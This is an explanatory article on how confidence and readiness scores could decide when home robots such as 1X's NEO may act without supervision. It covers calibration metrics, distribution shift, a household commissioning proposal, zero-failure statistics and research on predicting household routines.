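# Confidence scores that decide when a home robot may act without supervision

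## What a readiness score for a home robot has to measure

Home robots do household chores such as carrying dishes, folding laundry or tidying shelves. The general-purpose ones now coming to market do a few of these chores alone and depend on people for the rest, so somebody has to decide which chores a robot may do alone. One way to decide is to use a readiness score, a number meant to indicate whether a robot may do a given kind of task without human supervision. The rule that turns the score into permission is called the gate. The simplest gate lets the robot act by itself if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the robot defers, which means it waits, asks, or hands the task to a person.

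There appears to be no published long-term trial, in many homes, of a robot that may act unsupervised only when its confidence score is high enough. The available evidence comes from a proposal, some research systems, a few tests in real houses and the record of self-driving cars. Knowing how people supervise home robots today, and exactly what the score is supposed to measure, helps in judging this evidence.

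### How people supervise NEO

NEO is a humanoid robot from 1X that stands 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X began taking orders on 28 October 2025 and promised in its launch post, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. 1X also mentioned folding laundry and organizing shelves, but added that for any chore NEO doesn't yet know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot through the chore remotely while its software learns from the session.

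1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the same arrangement more boldly: the robot "works autonomously by default", although early buyers get only "foundational autonomy". Notebookcheck reported that 1X had not specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives the rule of thumb that a task of more than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone. SMARTmania's 2026 Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* recounts a journalist's early trial in which a person in a VR headset steered NEO throughout. The robot took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. NEO got new hands with touch sensing in 2026, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still judged that it needed reliable autonomy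 before it could handle everyday chores.

The owner has a good deal of control over the human helper. SMARTmania reports that an expert can connect only during a session the owner has scheduled, after the owner lets them in by voice or phone, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while they are connected. The owner also uses the app to set the hours when operators may take over, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X mostly decides what the robot may do when no human is connected. The company ships the skills and has initially blocked all cooking. The launch post distinguishes chores NEO knows from chores it doesn't, but gives no test for whether NEO knows a chore.

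In January, 1X (2026) announced a "World Model" that the company says lets NEO attempt tasks with objects and in surroundings it has never encountered. The model generates a short video of how the task should look and converts the video into movements. According to SMARTmania, it needs about twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion and has trouble with pouring. A list of permitted chores can work for a robot with a fixed repertoire. Once a robot can attempt almost anything you ask for, the list is not much of a guide to what it will do well, and something has to replace it.

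The public evidence on how well 1X's NEO works unsupervised consists of demonstrations and promises. On 30 April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full-scale production. The robots were going to its research lab and to internal home testing, with employees given priority for the first weeks' output and the first customer shipments planned for later that year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and cited the chief executive's promise of robots in homes before the end of the year.

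### Agreement, task success and harm

A maker's claim that its robot is "95% ready" to clear the table could mean at least three things, each measured with different data.

A readiness score could measure agreement. The robot watches the household for a month without moving and records what it expects a person to do next. Each record is a silent prediction, and agreement is the share of silent predictions that match what the person then did. These predictions are easy to collect, and the robot breaks nothing while making them. But agreement only measures whether the robot can predict what people do in this house, and a robot that predicts well can still drop mugs often. Agreement can also understate readiness. If the robot predicts that you will put a cup in the sink, but you leave it out to refill it, the prediction counts as wrong even though you wouldn't have minded much if the robot had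 put it in the sink. And a prediction can count as correct when it matches something nobody wants the robot to copy, such as leaving a pan on the heat.

Readiness could mean task success, or whether the robot completes the task as wanted when it acts on its own. Measuring this requires the robot to act, because predictions it makes without moving can't show whether it would have succeeded. A person also has to be there to judge the result and prevent accidents, such as a dropped mug.

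Neither figure can replace the other, and their average doesn't show how often the robot both picks the right chore and finishes it. If a robot picks the right chore in 95 of 100 situations and can physically manage the chore in 70, it does both in 65 to 70 of them, depending on how many of the situations it misjudges are also ones where it would physically fail. A maker that reports only the agreement figure can advertise 95% for a robot that succeeds at both in at most 70% of situations.

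A readiness score also has to measure harm, meaning how much damage a failure does. Dropping a towel and dropping a pan of hot oil each count as one failure, but a 98% success rate that is very good for carrying towels would be alarming for carrying hot oil. 1X's block on cooking seems to be based more on the potential for harm (heat, knives) than on a finding about competence. That is probably the right sort of rule, because data on serious harm build up slowly. A robot that causes an accident in one chore out of every hundred still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 chores in a row without one. At one chore a day, a clean record over most of a year would therefore show only, with about 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below 1%.

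A readiness score could combine all of this into a single number by weighting each failure by the harm it does, which is defensible if the weights are visible. It is simpler to keep confidence as the probability of being right and set the threshold according to how harmful a mistake would be and how disruptive an interruption would be.

### Permission for a kind of task, and a check before each action

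A gate can be a permission or a check. A person or a company can grant permission once for a kind of task, such as loading the dishwasher, based on the robot's record. The software can run a check before each action, based on what the cameras show at that moment, such as a wet glass near the edge. NEO's division of chores into known and unknown is a form of permission. Confidence, in the strict sense of the probability the robot gives to one prediction or one attempt being right, is part of the check.

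A score used only to grant permission for a task can, like any average, hide frequent failures on part of that task. Suppose a robot makes 100 trips from table to dishwasher, ten of them with wine glasses. It breaks a glass on five of those ten trips and makes no mistakes on the other ninety. With a 95% success rate, it gets permission to carry dishes, but it keeps breaking a glass on half of its trips with wine glasses.

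A check before each action has the opposite problem. If a chore takes 20 actions, each with a 99% chance of success, and any failure ruins the chore, the robot completes it only about 82% of the time (0.99^20, assuming failures are independent). Every action would pass a threshold of 98%, but the chore would still fail nearly one time in five. The check may also measure the wrong thing.

Zollo and Zemel (*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) studied vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. They used the probability a model assigned to its chosen next movement as an estimate of the chance that the whole task would succeed. In simulated tasks, this estimate became more informative until about halfway through, then often got worse towards the end. A model can assign high probability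 to its next movement even after the task can no longer succeed, because the next movement may still be clear.

Zollo and Zemel also sketched a check before contact, using a simulated robot told to put a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would halt if its confidence was in the lowest tenth of the model's usual range for that stage of the task and it was within a few inches of an object or already touching one. In one run, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot knocked the bottle down. The rule might have stopped the robot before contact and passed the job to a person. In another run, the rule would have interrupted a grasp in a trial that ended well. Both runs were hand-picked, and Zollo and Zemel did not build the proximity detector that the rule requires, so we don't know how many accidents it would prevent for each needless halt. Low confidence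 is not yet a problem when the robot is away from any object, so the proximity condition is still a sensible way to add a crude measure of harm to the check.

A home robot plausibly needs both permission to act unsupervised and a check that can overrule that permission on a given day. The permission would be based on the robot's task success under supervision.

### Calibration

If a gate is to compare confidence with a threshold, the confidence has to mean something. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Write C for the confidence and Y for the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A perfectly calibrated robot satisfies

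P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

In words: of all the attempts to which it gives 0.8, 80% succeed.

If a robot makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9 and seven are right, its observed accuracy is 0.7 and its calibration gap is 0.2. The gap could reflect overconfidence or chance. A perfectly calibrated robot would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so ten predictions are enough to suspect overconfidence but not to establish it.

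Real predictions come at many levels of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) handles this by sorting the predictions into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap in each group, and averaging the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |success rate in group m − average confidence in group m|

where group m holds n_m of the N predictions. With everything at 0.9 there is one group and the ECE is simply 0.2.

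Checking calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence takes many trials. If a group has only ten predictions at 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated robot will show an average gap of about 0.07 between its confidence and its success rate, by chance alone. Zollo and Zemel used 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks, divided into 12 groups of about 42. They stayed in simulation partly because an equivalent study on physical hardware would take thousands of robot executions, more than a single household will supply.

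The Brier score doesn't require grouping predictions. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. In the example, each of the seven right predictions contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.5, so the mean over ten predictions is 0.25.

What would the robot have scored had it reported 0.7 instead? Seven times 0.09 plus three times 0.49, over ten, is 0.21. No other constant does better, and the algebra shows why. If the true chance of success is p and the robot reports c, the expected Brier score is

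p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is the unpredictability of the task, which the reported confidence c cannot change. The term before it is the squared distance between c and the true probability p, so it is zero only when c = p. In this example the two terms are 0.04 and 0.21, which add up to 0.25. Because reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, this measure is called a proper scoring rule.

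A small change can make a scoring rule improper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, then with p = 0.7 the honest report of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1.0 would have a penalty of only 0.30. A robot trained to minimize that penalty would drift towards claiming certainty. Negative log-likelihood is another proper rule, with a penalty of −log(c) for a success and −log(1 − c) for a failure. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A failure at 0.99 has a penalty of 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 0.999 the Brier penalty is almost unchanged, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. The harsher rule may be preferable for a robot that handles hot liquids.

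### Ranking, coverage and executed error

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and the way it fails matters a lot for gates. A robot that succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts and reports 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to let it act, because it is the same for an attempt that will smash a vase as for one that will succeed.

This robot's score lacks ranking quality, the ability to put failures below successes. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. This robot gets 0.5 because its confidence is always 0.7, which makes every pair a tie.

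Two more quantities describe the gate. Coverage is the share of situations in which the gate lets the robot act alone, and executed error is the error rate in those situations. Reports have to give both, because a robot can reach a very low executed error by almost never acting alone, or full coverage by acting alone even when its confidence is low.

Three invented robots each face 100 situations and can succeed in 70 of them. Robot A reports a confidence of 0.7 in every situation. Robot B reports 0.9 in fifty situations, where it succeeds in 45, and 0.5 in the other fifty, where it succeeds in 25. Robot C succeeds and fails in the same situations as B, but reports 0.99 where B reports 0.9 and 0.95 where B reports 0.5. Each robot may act without supervision when it reports at least 0.8.

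| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage | Executed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0% | never acts alone |
| Robot B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 50% | 10% |
| Robot C | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 100% | 30% |

A and B have the same success rate and the same perfect ECE, but only B's scores are useful for a gate. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 does not help A, because it then acts every time and fails 30% of the time. C ranks its attempts exactly as well as B does, but its scores are so inflated that the gate never blocks an attempt. The Brier score reflects both faults to some extent, since a robot scores better when its confidence matches its success rate and when that confidence departs from the average for good reason. But it combines the two faults in one number, so a buyer who saw only 0.21 and 0.28 could not tell which robot had which fault.

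Zollo and Zemel found something like robot C in practice. They averaged a model's confidence over all the steps of a task so far, and this average separated failed runs from successful ones better than the latest reading did. As the task went on, the Brier score improved but ECE generally got worse. Near the end of the task, even the lowest-confidence group of runs had high confidence, yet almost none of them succeeded.

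### Platt scaling, and what happens in another house

Robot C's fault is the easier one to repair. Platt scaling takes a set of past attempts with known outcomes and fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to corrected confidence:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

The parameter α sets how steep the curve is, and β shifts it up or down. Fitting chooses the pair that minimizes negative log-likelihood on the past attempts. This changes only the number the robot reports, not its movements. For robot C, the fit gives α ≈ 54.93 and β ≈ −52.18, which maps 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.95 to 0.5. C's scores now match B's, and the same gate at 0.8 gives 50% coverage with 10% executed error.

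The procedure does nothing for robot A. Every attempt has the same raw confidence, so every attempt gets the same output, and 0.7 was already correct. More generally, as long as α is positive, the curve keeps the attempts in the same order, so it cannot change AUROC. A two-parameter curve can correct confidence that is generally too high or too low, but the robot needs better information about its situation to make distinctions that its raw confidence doesn't contain.

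The correction also depends on the attempts used to make it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations used to calibrate a score and those in which the robot uses it. For a home robot, the obvious case is a different home. (Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, has a relevant thirty-home test.) Some shifts are benign. If robot B moves to a cluttered house where 80 of 100 situations are of the hard kind, and attempts scored 0.9 and 0.5 still succeed as often as before, coverage falls from 50% to 20% and executed error stays at 10%. The robot asks for help more often, as it should. A shift is dangerous when it changes how often attempts with a given score succeed. Suppose the new kitchen has glossy counters that confuse the cameras, and attempts scored 0.9 now succeed 60% of the time. Coverage is still 50% and the owner sees the same scores as before, but executed error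 has risen from 10% to 40%. Someone has to check outcomes in the new house, because the scores don't reveal the change.

Zollo and Zemel acknowledge this limit in their own work. They tested their models mostly on familiar kinds of task, all in simulation, and they warn that a well-calibrated robot may still fail frequently, behave unpredictably under distribution shift, or break physical safety limits. Their recalibration experiments also show roughly how much data it might take to recalibrate a robot in each home. They fitted their curves on a fifth of the 500 trials, or 100 attempts with known outcomes. A household that runs the dishwasher once a day would need more than three months of supervised loading to collect as many.

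## A proposal: watch the household, predict, and score the predictions

A robot in a household that runs the dishwasher once a day gets few chances to practise loading it, but many chances to watch people do things. Brad Weston (2025), in *A Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Agents in the Home*, proposed that every home robot should begin by watching. He called the proposal Household Safety Commissioning and published it himself on a blog in August 2025. It is short and has not been tested in a trial, but it clearly sets out the idea that a robot should predict correctly before it gets permission to act.

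### From passive listening to permission

Weston has in mind a robot that recognises faces, senses moods and anticipates what people need. He argues that the more such a robot senses, the more dangerous it is if it acts before it understands the household's rules. So at first the robot only observes routines and records rules that the owner gives it in ordinary speech, such as never entering the bedroom when the door is closed.

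The robot then silently predicts what it would do, and its score depends partly on how well these predictions match what the people in the house do. Next, it suggests actions, and a person approves or declines each one. Finally, it gets permission to act alone on individual tasks where its confidence is "consistently high". Lights, music and weather reports work from the first day because they carry little risk.

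Weston wants the whole industry to adopt this proposal for any robot that moves among people, recognises them and can act by itself. He asks for a commissioning period of at least "7–14" days, without saying when seven would be enough. Owners could edit the stored rules, and each new role would need their consent.

The score has five factors: prediction accuracy, compliance with the household's rules, the share of suggestions that people approve, the severity of past errors, and the recent trend in performance. Weston calls it a confidence index, but it is a readiness score because it is used to decide whether the robot may do a kind of task unsupervised. He gives no formula, weights or threshold.

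### What the household gains, and what it gives up

The best argument in the proposal is Weston's explanation of why factory training isn't enough. A factory can teach a robot to grip a plate, but it can't teach it when this family feeds the cat, or that nobody opens the front door without asking. An owner can state a rule like the one about the door in one sentence, and the robot can follow it from then on without any statistics. By watching the household, the robot can also learn habits that nobody thinks to mention.

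Watching first also exposes a bad predictor without doing any physical harm. If 30 out of 140 silent predictions are wrong, the household can be fairly sure the true error rate is above 15% and has good reason to withhold permission.

Watching the household intrudes on its privacy. Weston lists visitors' identities, personal schedules, family conflicts and medical cues among the things the robot might learn. A useful robot probably can't avoid learning some of this. Massimiliano Zecca, who co-led an engineering report on home care robots, explains in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* that such a robot has to track a person's wellbeing and surroundings to give the right support at the right time.

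Weston proposes that the robot process data locally by default, signal when its sensors are active, and let the owner delete all raw data. This protects the household from outsiders better than it protects the people in the house from each other, because a guest or a teenager can't delete anything. The robot may also keep what it learned from a recording after the recording is deleted. And once the owner deletes the recordings, nobody can check whether the robot scored its own predictions fairly. Robot makers apparently haven't settled these questions either. In WBOC's *Oak Forest Robotics Publishes Open Standard for Privacy and Safety*, a press release, the company's founder says he found no shared position among them.

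### Five factors in one number

The simplest formula that fits Weston's description is a weighted average. Put each factor on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best. For severity, 1 means that the robot's errors were harmless and 0 means that they were as bad as they could be. Then

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the factors and the weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1. The robot may act alone if R is at least 0.85, say.

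Suppose a robot scores 0.98 for accuracy, 0.99 for rule compliance, 0.97 for approvals, 0.40 for severity and 0.96 for recent trend. It is nearly always right, but its mistakes cause serious damage. With equal weights, R is 0.86 and the robot passes. If the other four factors were perfect, the severity score could drop to 0.25 before the robot stopped passing.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If severity counts for 22% of the score instead of 20%, and the other four factors share the rest equally, the same robot scores just under 0.85 and fails. A maker who sets the weights after seeing the data can therefore largely decide whether the robot passes.

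A geometric mean, which multiplies the five factors and takes the fifth root, gives more weight to a low factor. This robot gets 0.82 and fails. But with a severity of 0.50, which is still low, it would get 0.853 and pass.

A separate minimum for each factor works better. If every factor has to reach 0.90, the robot fails on severity however accurate it is. For some rules, even a minimum of 0.99 is too low. A robot that passes a closed bedroom door ten times a day and stays out 99% of the time will go in about once every ten days. The software should block that action, as 1X blocks cooking.

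Minimums are more sensitive to luck, though. Suppose the robot's suggestions deserve approval 95% of the time and the household judges 20 of them. The robot will get fewer than 18 approvals, and so miss the minimum of 0.90, about 8% of the time. If all five factors carried the same risk independently, a robot that was good enough on every factor would still fail at least one about a third of the time. That is annoying but safe, since the household keeps supervising. Passing a robot that isn't good enough is worse. A robot whose suggestions deserve approval only 80% of the time will still get at least 18 approvals out of 20 about one time in five.

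Some of the factors also aren't available during the passive stage. There are no approvals to count (and approvals are weak evidence if people give them out of habit). There is also no record of how severe the robot's mistakes are, because it hasn't done anything yet. Someone would have to judge how bad each wrong prediction would have been if the robot had acted on it.

The recent trend mostly counts the same predictions a second time, and in small samples it is largely noise. A robot with a steady 90% agreement rate has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 100% on its next 20 predictions, and about the same chance of scoring 80% or less. It would be safer to withdraw permission when the trend falls than to grant it when the trend rises. A robot can also raise its accuracy by adding easy predictions.

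### What two weeks can show

Suppose none of this goes wrong and the robot finishes its commissioning period without a single error. How low must its error rate be?

If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

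p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound, which Carter and Woolson (2004) derive in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical studies in which no patient has had a given side effect. They warn against concluding from such a study that the treatment is harmless. For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this approximation to surgeons for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

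| Error-free trials | Example | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two spills in two weeks | 78% | 150% |
| 14 | one dishwasher load a day for 14 days | 19% | 21% |
| 70 | ten predictions a day for 7 days | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 140 | ten predictions a day for 14 days | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2,995 | ten predictions a day for 300 days | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So after a fortnight of ten predictions a day with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 47, or 2.1%. A single error would raise that bound to 3.3%. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials, or ten months at ten a day. For a chore that comes up once a week, like cleaning up a spill, that many trials would take more than 57 years.

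Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes independent trials and households are repetitive. Ten predictions about the same breakfast provide less evidence than ten about unrelated events. If all the predictions made in one day tended to be right or wrong together, the 140 predictions would count as only about 14 independent ones, and the bound would be 19% instead of 2.1%.

The robot also has to notice its errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide, advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a report that it found none. If a robot in the kitchen predicts that someone will take the bins out, it can't see whether they did, and a lenient scoring program might drop that case or count the prediction as correct.

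Two successful cleanups can't rule out a failure rate as high as 78%, but one could reasonably object that nobody really believes the robot might fail that often if the same model has cleaned up hundreds of spills elsewhere. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that people should use such prior information when they have seen no failures yet. It adds that a cautious upper bound can backfire if someone later uses it as an estimate when making a decision.

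Their Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution for the error rate and updates it with the new trials. If every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the 95% upper bound after two spills without an error is 63%. Suppose instead that experience in other homes supports an expected error rate of 1%, with about as much weight as 100 earlier spills (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99). The upper bound is then 3.0% before any spills in this home and 2.9% after two without an error.

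The second answer is much more useful, but it is based almost entirely on data from other people's homes. Its accuracy depends on how closely this home resembles them, and Weston's case for commissioning is based on the ways it differs. The prior from other homes may be quite good for wiping a vinyl floor, but it is close to worthless for the household's own rules.

### What happens after the first mistake

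Watching the household for longer would narrow the bound on the prediction error, but it wouldn't show whether the robot would succeed at the task. The person's action may be only one of several good ones, and the robot never observes what its own action would have caused. For example, if the person lifts a full pan by one handle, as the robot would have done, the prediction counts as a match even if the robot's grip is too weak to hold the pan.

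The gap between agreement and success tends to widen as chores get longer. Under the assumptions that gave 82% for a 20-step chore (99% per step, independent steps, no recovery), a 100-step chore succeeds only 37% of the time.

In the other 63% of attempts, the outcome depends on what the robot does after its first mistake. Ross and Bagnell studied this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for systems that learn by copying an expert. Such a system learns from the situations that the expert gets into. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never showed it, where its 1% error rate no longer applies. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it learned from.

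Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of doing the task, T is the number of steps, each step costs at most 1, and ε is the error rate in the situations the expert gets into. T is squared because a longer task offers more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

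A robot with ε = 0.01 that gets every step wrong after its first mistake gets 2.0 steps wrong on average in a 20-step chore and 7.2 in a 40-step chore, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A robot that always recovered immediately would average 0.2 and 0.4. At 100 steps, the bound T²ε reaches 100, meaning that every step could be wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at the number of steps in the task.

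The ability to recover from mistakes changes this. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. For example, u is small for putting a cup in the wrong place and large for dropping it. But ε in this bound is the error rate in situations the robot itself gets into, which silent prediction can't measure because the robot only watches.

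Their remedy is a training method called DAgger. The robot acts, the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the robot reached, and the robot trains again on everything collected so far. At home, a person would supervise the robot's practice and correct it after it has gone wrong. Weston's suggestion stage comes closest to this, but there the person stops a bad action before it happens, so the robot still learns little about recovering from one.

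The quadratic bound is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that growth with the square of the task length is avoidable. If training uses the logarithmic loss, the expert is consistent, and one set of learned parameters covers the whole task, the worst-case gap between the copy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the length. If the total possible penalty is also fixed, the gap need not grow at all. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy did not fall further behind the expert on longer tasks.

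The theory is less reassuring for physical movement. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that such guarantees require the learner to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible for a chess move but not for the angle of a joint. They prove that a simple copying policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. Policies can avoid this by committing to several movements at a time or by sampling their movements in more complex ways. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help, but a household where people load the dishwasher competently doesn't provide much of that range, because plates rarely slip.

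These results suggest that high agreement about which chore comes next may carry over reasonably well, since that is a choice among a few options, but that agreement about the movements should be trusted less. They don't give a success rate for any particular robot.

### How well prediction error forecasts success on real robots

Robot researchers already use something close to silent prediction. They set aside some recorded demonstrations, show a trained model the camera images from them, and measure how far its predicted movements are from the demonstrator's. If a low error on these recordings meant a high success rate on the robot, it would save a lot of work.

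*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested this with four kinds of control model on a cheap robot arm. The task was to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained the models on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their prediction error on 25 others, and compared that error with the outcomes of 930 attempts on the real arm.

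Within each kind of model, lower error went with more success, but error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success. Across different kinds of model trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

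Part of that reversal comes from the measurement, because some models predicted further ahead than others and errors grow with distance into the future. The other cause is that the arm often never moved. This happened in 96% of attempts by the model with the lowest error and in 47% of attempts by another model, SmolVLA. Testing on the recordings couldn't reveal the problem, because every demonstrator eventually moved. Predicting no movement even lowered the measured error slightly, because many recordings began with a pause.

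When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the prediction error got slightly worse. The two error figures came from somewhat different images, so they aren't strictly comparable. The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, and the arm started more often in brighter light.

Prediction error was much more useful once the arm was moving. Among the attempts in which SmolVLA started, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. SmolVLA and a fourth model, π0.5, had almost the same error at 200 demonstrations and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the attempts they started. Over all attempts, SmolVLA succeeded in only 38% because it often failed to start, while π0.5 still succeeded in 73%. Cowling studied one task on one arm in one laboratory,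 so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But prediction error probably misses failures such as not starting in other settings too, because no recording of people doing a chore can include the ways in which only a robot fails.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) got better forecasts by measuring the error only at the decisive moments of a task. A robot moving a bottle can take many different paths through the air without harm, but it has much less freedom in how it grips the bottle. The path takes longer than the grip, so it dominates an ordinary average of the error. Huang and colleagues used an AI model to mark moments such as contact, grasping and fine alignment in the recordings. They scored the predictions only there, allowing for small differences in timing and for the way the robot smooths its movements.

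Across 27 versions of robot control models in simulation, the new measure of error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. The version with the lowest error on the new measure also had the highest success rate, while the version with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often.

A readiness score could use this idea by giving more weight to predictions about the moment of contact than to predictions about the walk across the kitchen. However, ranking versions correctly isn't enough to decide whether a robot may act without supervision, because the better of two versions might still succeed only 60% of the time.

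Huang and colleagues also found that the forecasts became weaker and less consistent in two of their four real-world tasks, where different people recorded the training and test demonstrations. In one of those tasks, unplugging a cable in unfamiliar surroundings, higher error went with better performance even under the new measure. In a home, a robot that learned from one parent and is tested on the other's dishwashing could score lower because the two parents wash dishes differently.

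## Predicting what people will do next, then acting or holding back

Weston's proposal requires a robot that can learn a household's habits by watching. Researchers have measured how well robots do this, mostly in simulated homes, and some have added a rule for when the robot should act on a prediction.

### Learning a household's routine

Patel and Chernova (2022) built a simulated dataset, HOMER, for *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* because existing recordings of homes either tracked objects for only a few hours or covered weeks without tracking objects. They asked 21 online workers when they usually do things like eating breakfast or doing laundry, had 23 people script the steps, and combined the answers into five households in an apartment with 108 objects.

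Their model uses the time and each object's current place to predict which objects will move in the next half hour and where they will go. After 50 days of observation, it predicted the right place for 40.5% of the objects that the resident went on to use and a wrong place for 3.8%. It missed the other 55.7%. It also predicted moves for 0.8% of the objects that the resident didn't use.

That 0.8% matters because most objects in a home are unused at any given moment. Suppose the resident uses five of the 108 objects in a half hour. At these rates, the robot would move about 2.0 objects to the right place, 0.2 to a wrong place, and 0.8 that should have stayed where they were, so about one move in three would be a mistake.

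The predictions improved as the observation period grew from 5 to 50 days, and five days were enough to beat two older methods. Training the model on the other four households first led to more correct predictions, but this advantage shrank as more days of data came in. The pretrained model also moved slightly more unused objects because it applied other people's habits to the new home.

Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, made the data less predictable by adding variations, such as cereal on some mornings and oatmeal on others. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted moves that were right, so the same thing as agreement) with recall (the share of actual moves that the model predicted):

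F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After 60 days of observation in each of three households, the 2022 model scored 0.43. A new model, SLaTe-PRO, which also uses what happened earlier in the day, scored 0.52, or 0.57 when given the resident's current activity.

The regularity of the activity made a bigger difference than the choice of model. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.22 higher on objects from activities with steady start times than on those from activities whose start times varied by more than an hour. One resident used toothpaste at almost the same time every day, and every method scored 0.97 on it. The robot can be ready to put out the toothpaste long before it is ready to set out dinner, and a household average would hide that difference.

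SLaTe-PRO could also defer by asking the resident a question when its prediction was uncertain. This raised its F1 from 0.57 to 0.60 when the resident's answers were always correct. It asked about 18% of the time, which would be nearly twenty questions a day for a robot that makes a prediction every ten minutes from 6 am to midnight. That seems like a lot of interruption for a gain of 0.03 in F1.

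Simple counting works almost as well as SLaTe-PRO. In *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026) counted which activity or object had followed each recent sequence over 65 days. Counting scored 0.72 and SLaTe-PRO 0.74 on their version of the F1 score, which isn't comparable with the 2023 figures. Counting took about eight seconds to train, compared with more than three hours for SLaTe-PRO.

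The researchers then added a confidence threshold. When the counts gave the predicted object a probability below 0.5, the program had a language model choose among the most likely candidates. This improved results by only 0.01 on the original data. But when the researchers simulated disturbances by other people, pets and toddlers, the combined system outperformed SLaTe-PRO by 0.05 to 0.20.

But these counts are a poor basis for deciding when the robot may act. If a sequence occurred only once in training, whatever followed it gets a probability of 1. The program also uses the longest sequence it can match, and long sequences are the most likely to have occurred only once. It can therefore assign a prediction a probability of 1 based on a single day's data.

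Datasets of real recordings in this area are still small. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (October 2026) uses five days of video of one person's desk routine to test whether repeated exposure improves prediction. It labels each of 1,146 frames with the most natural help at that moment, or with no action. Because these labels describe what the robot should do, they avoid a weakness of agreement as a measure.

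### What happens when the robot acts on its predictions

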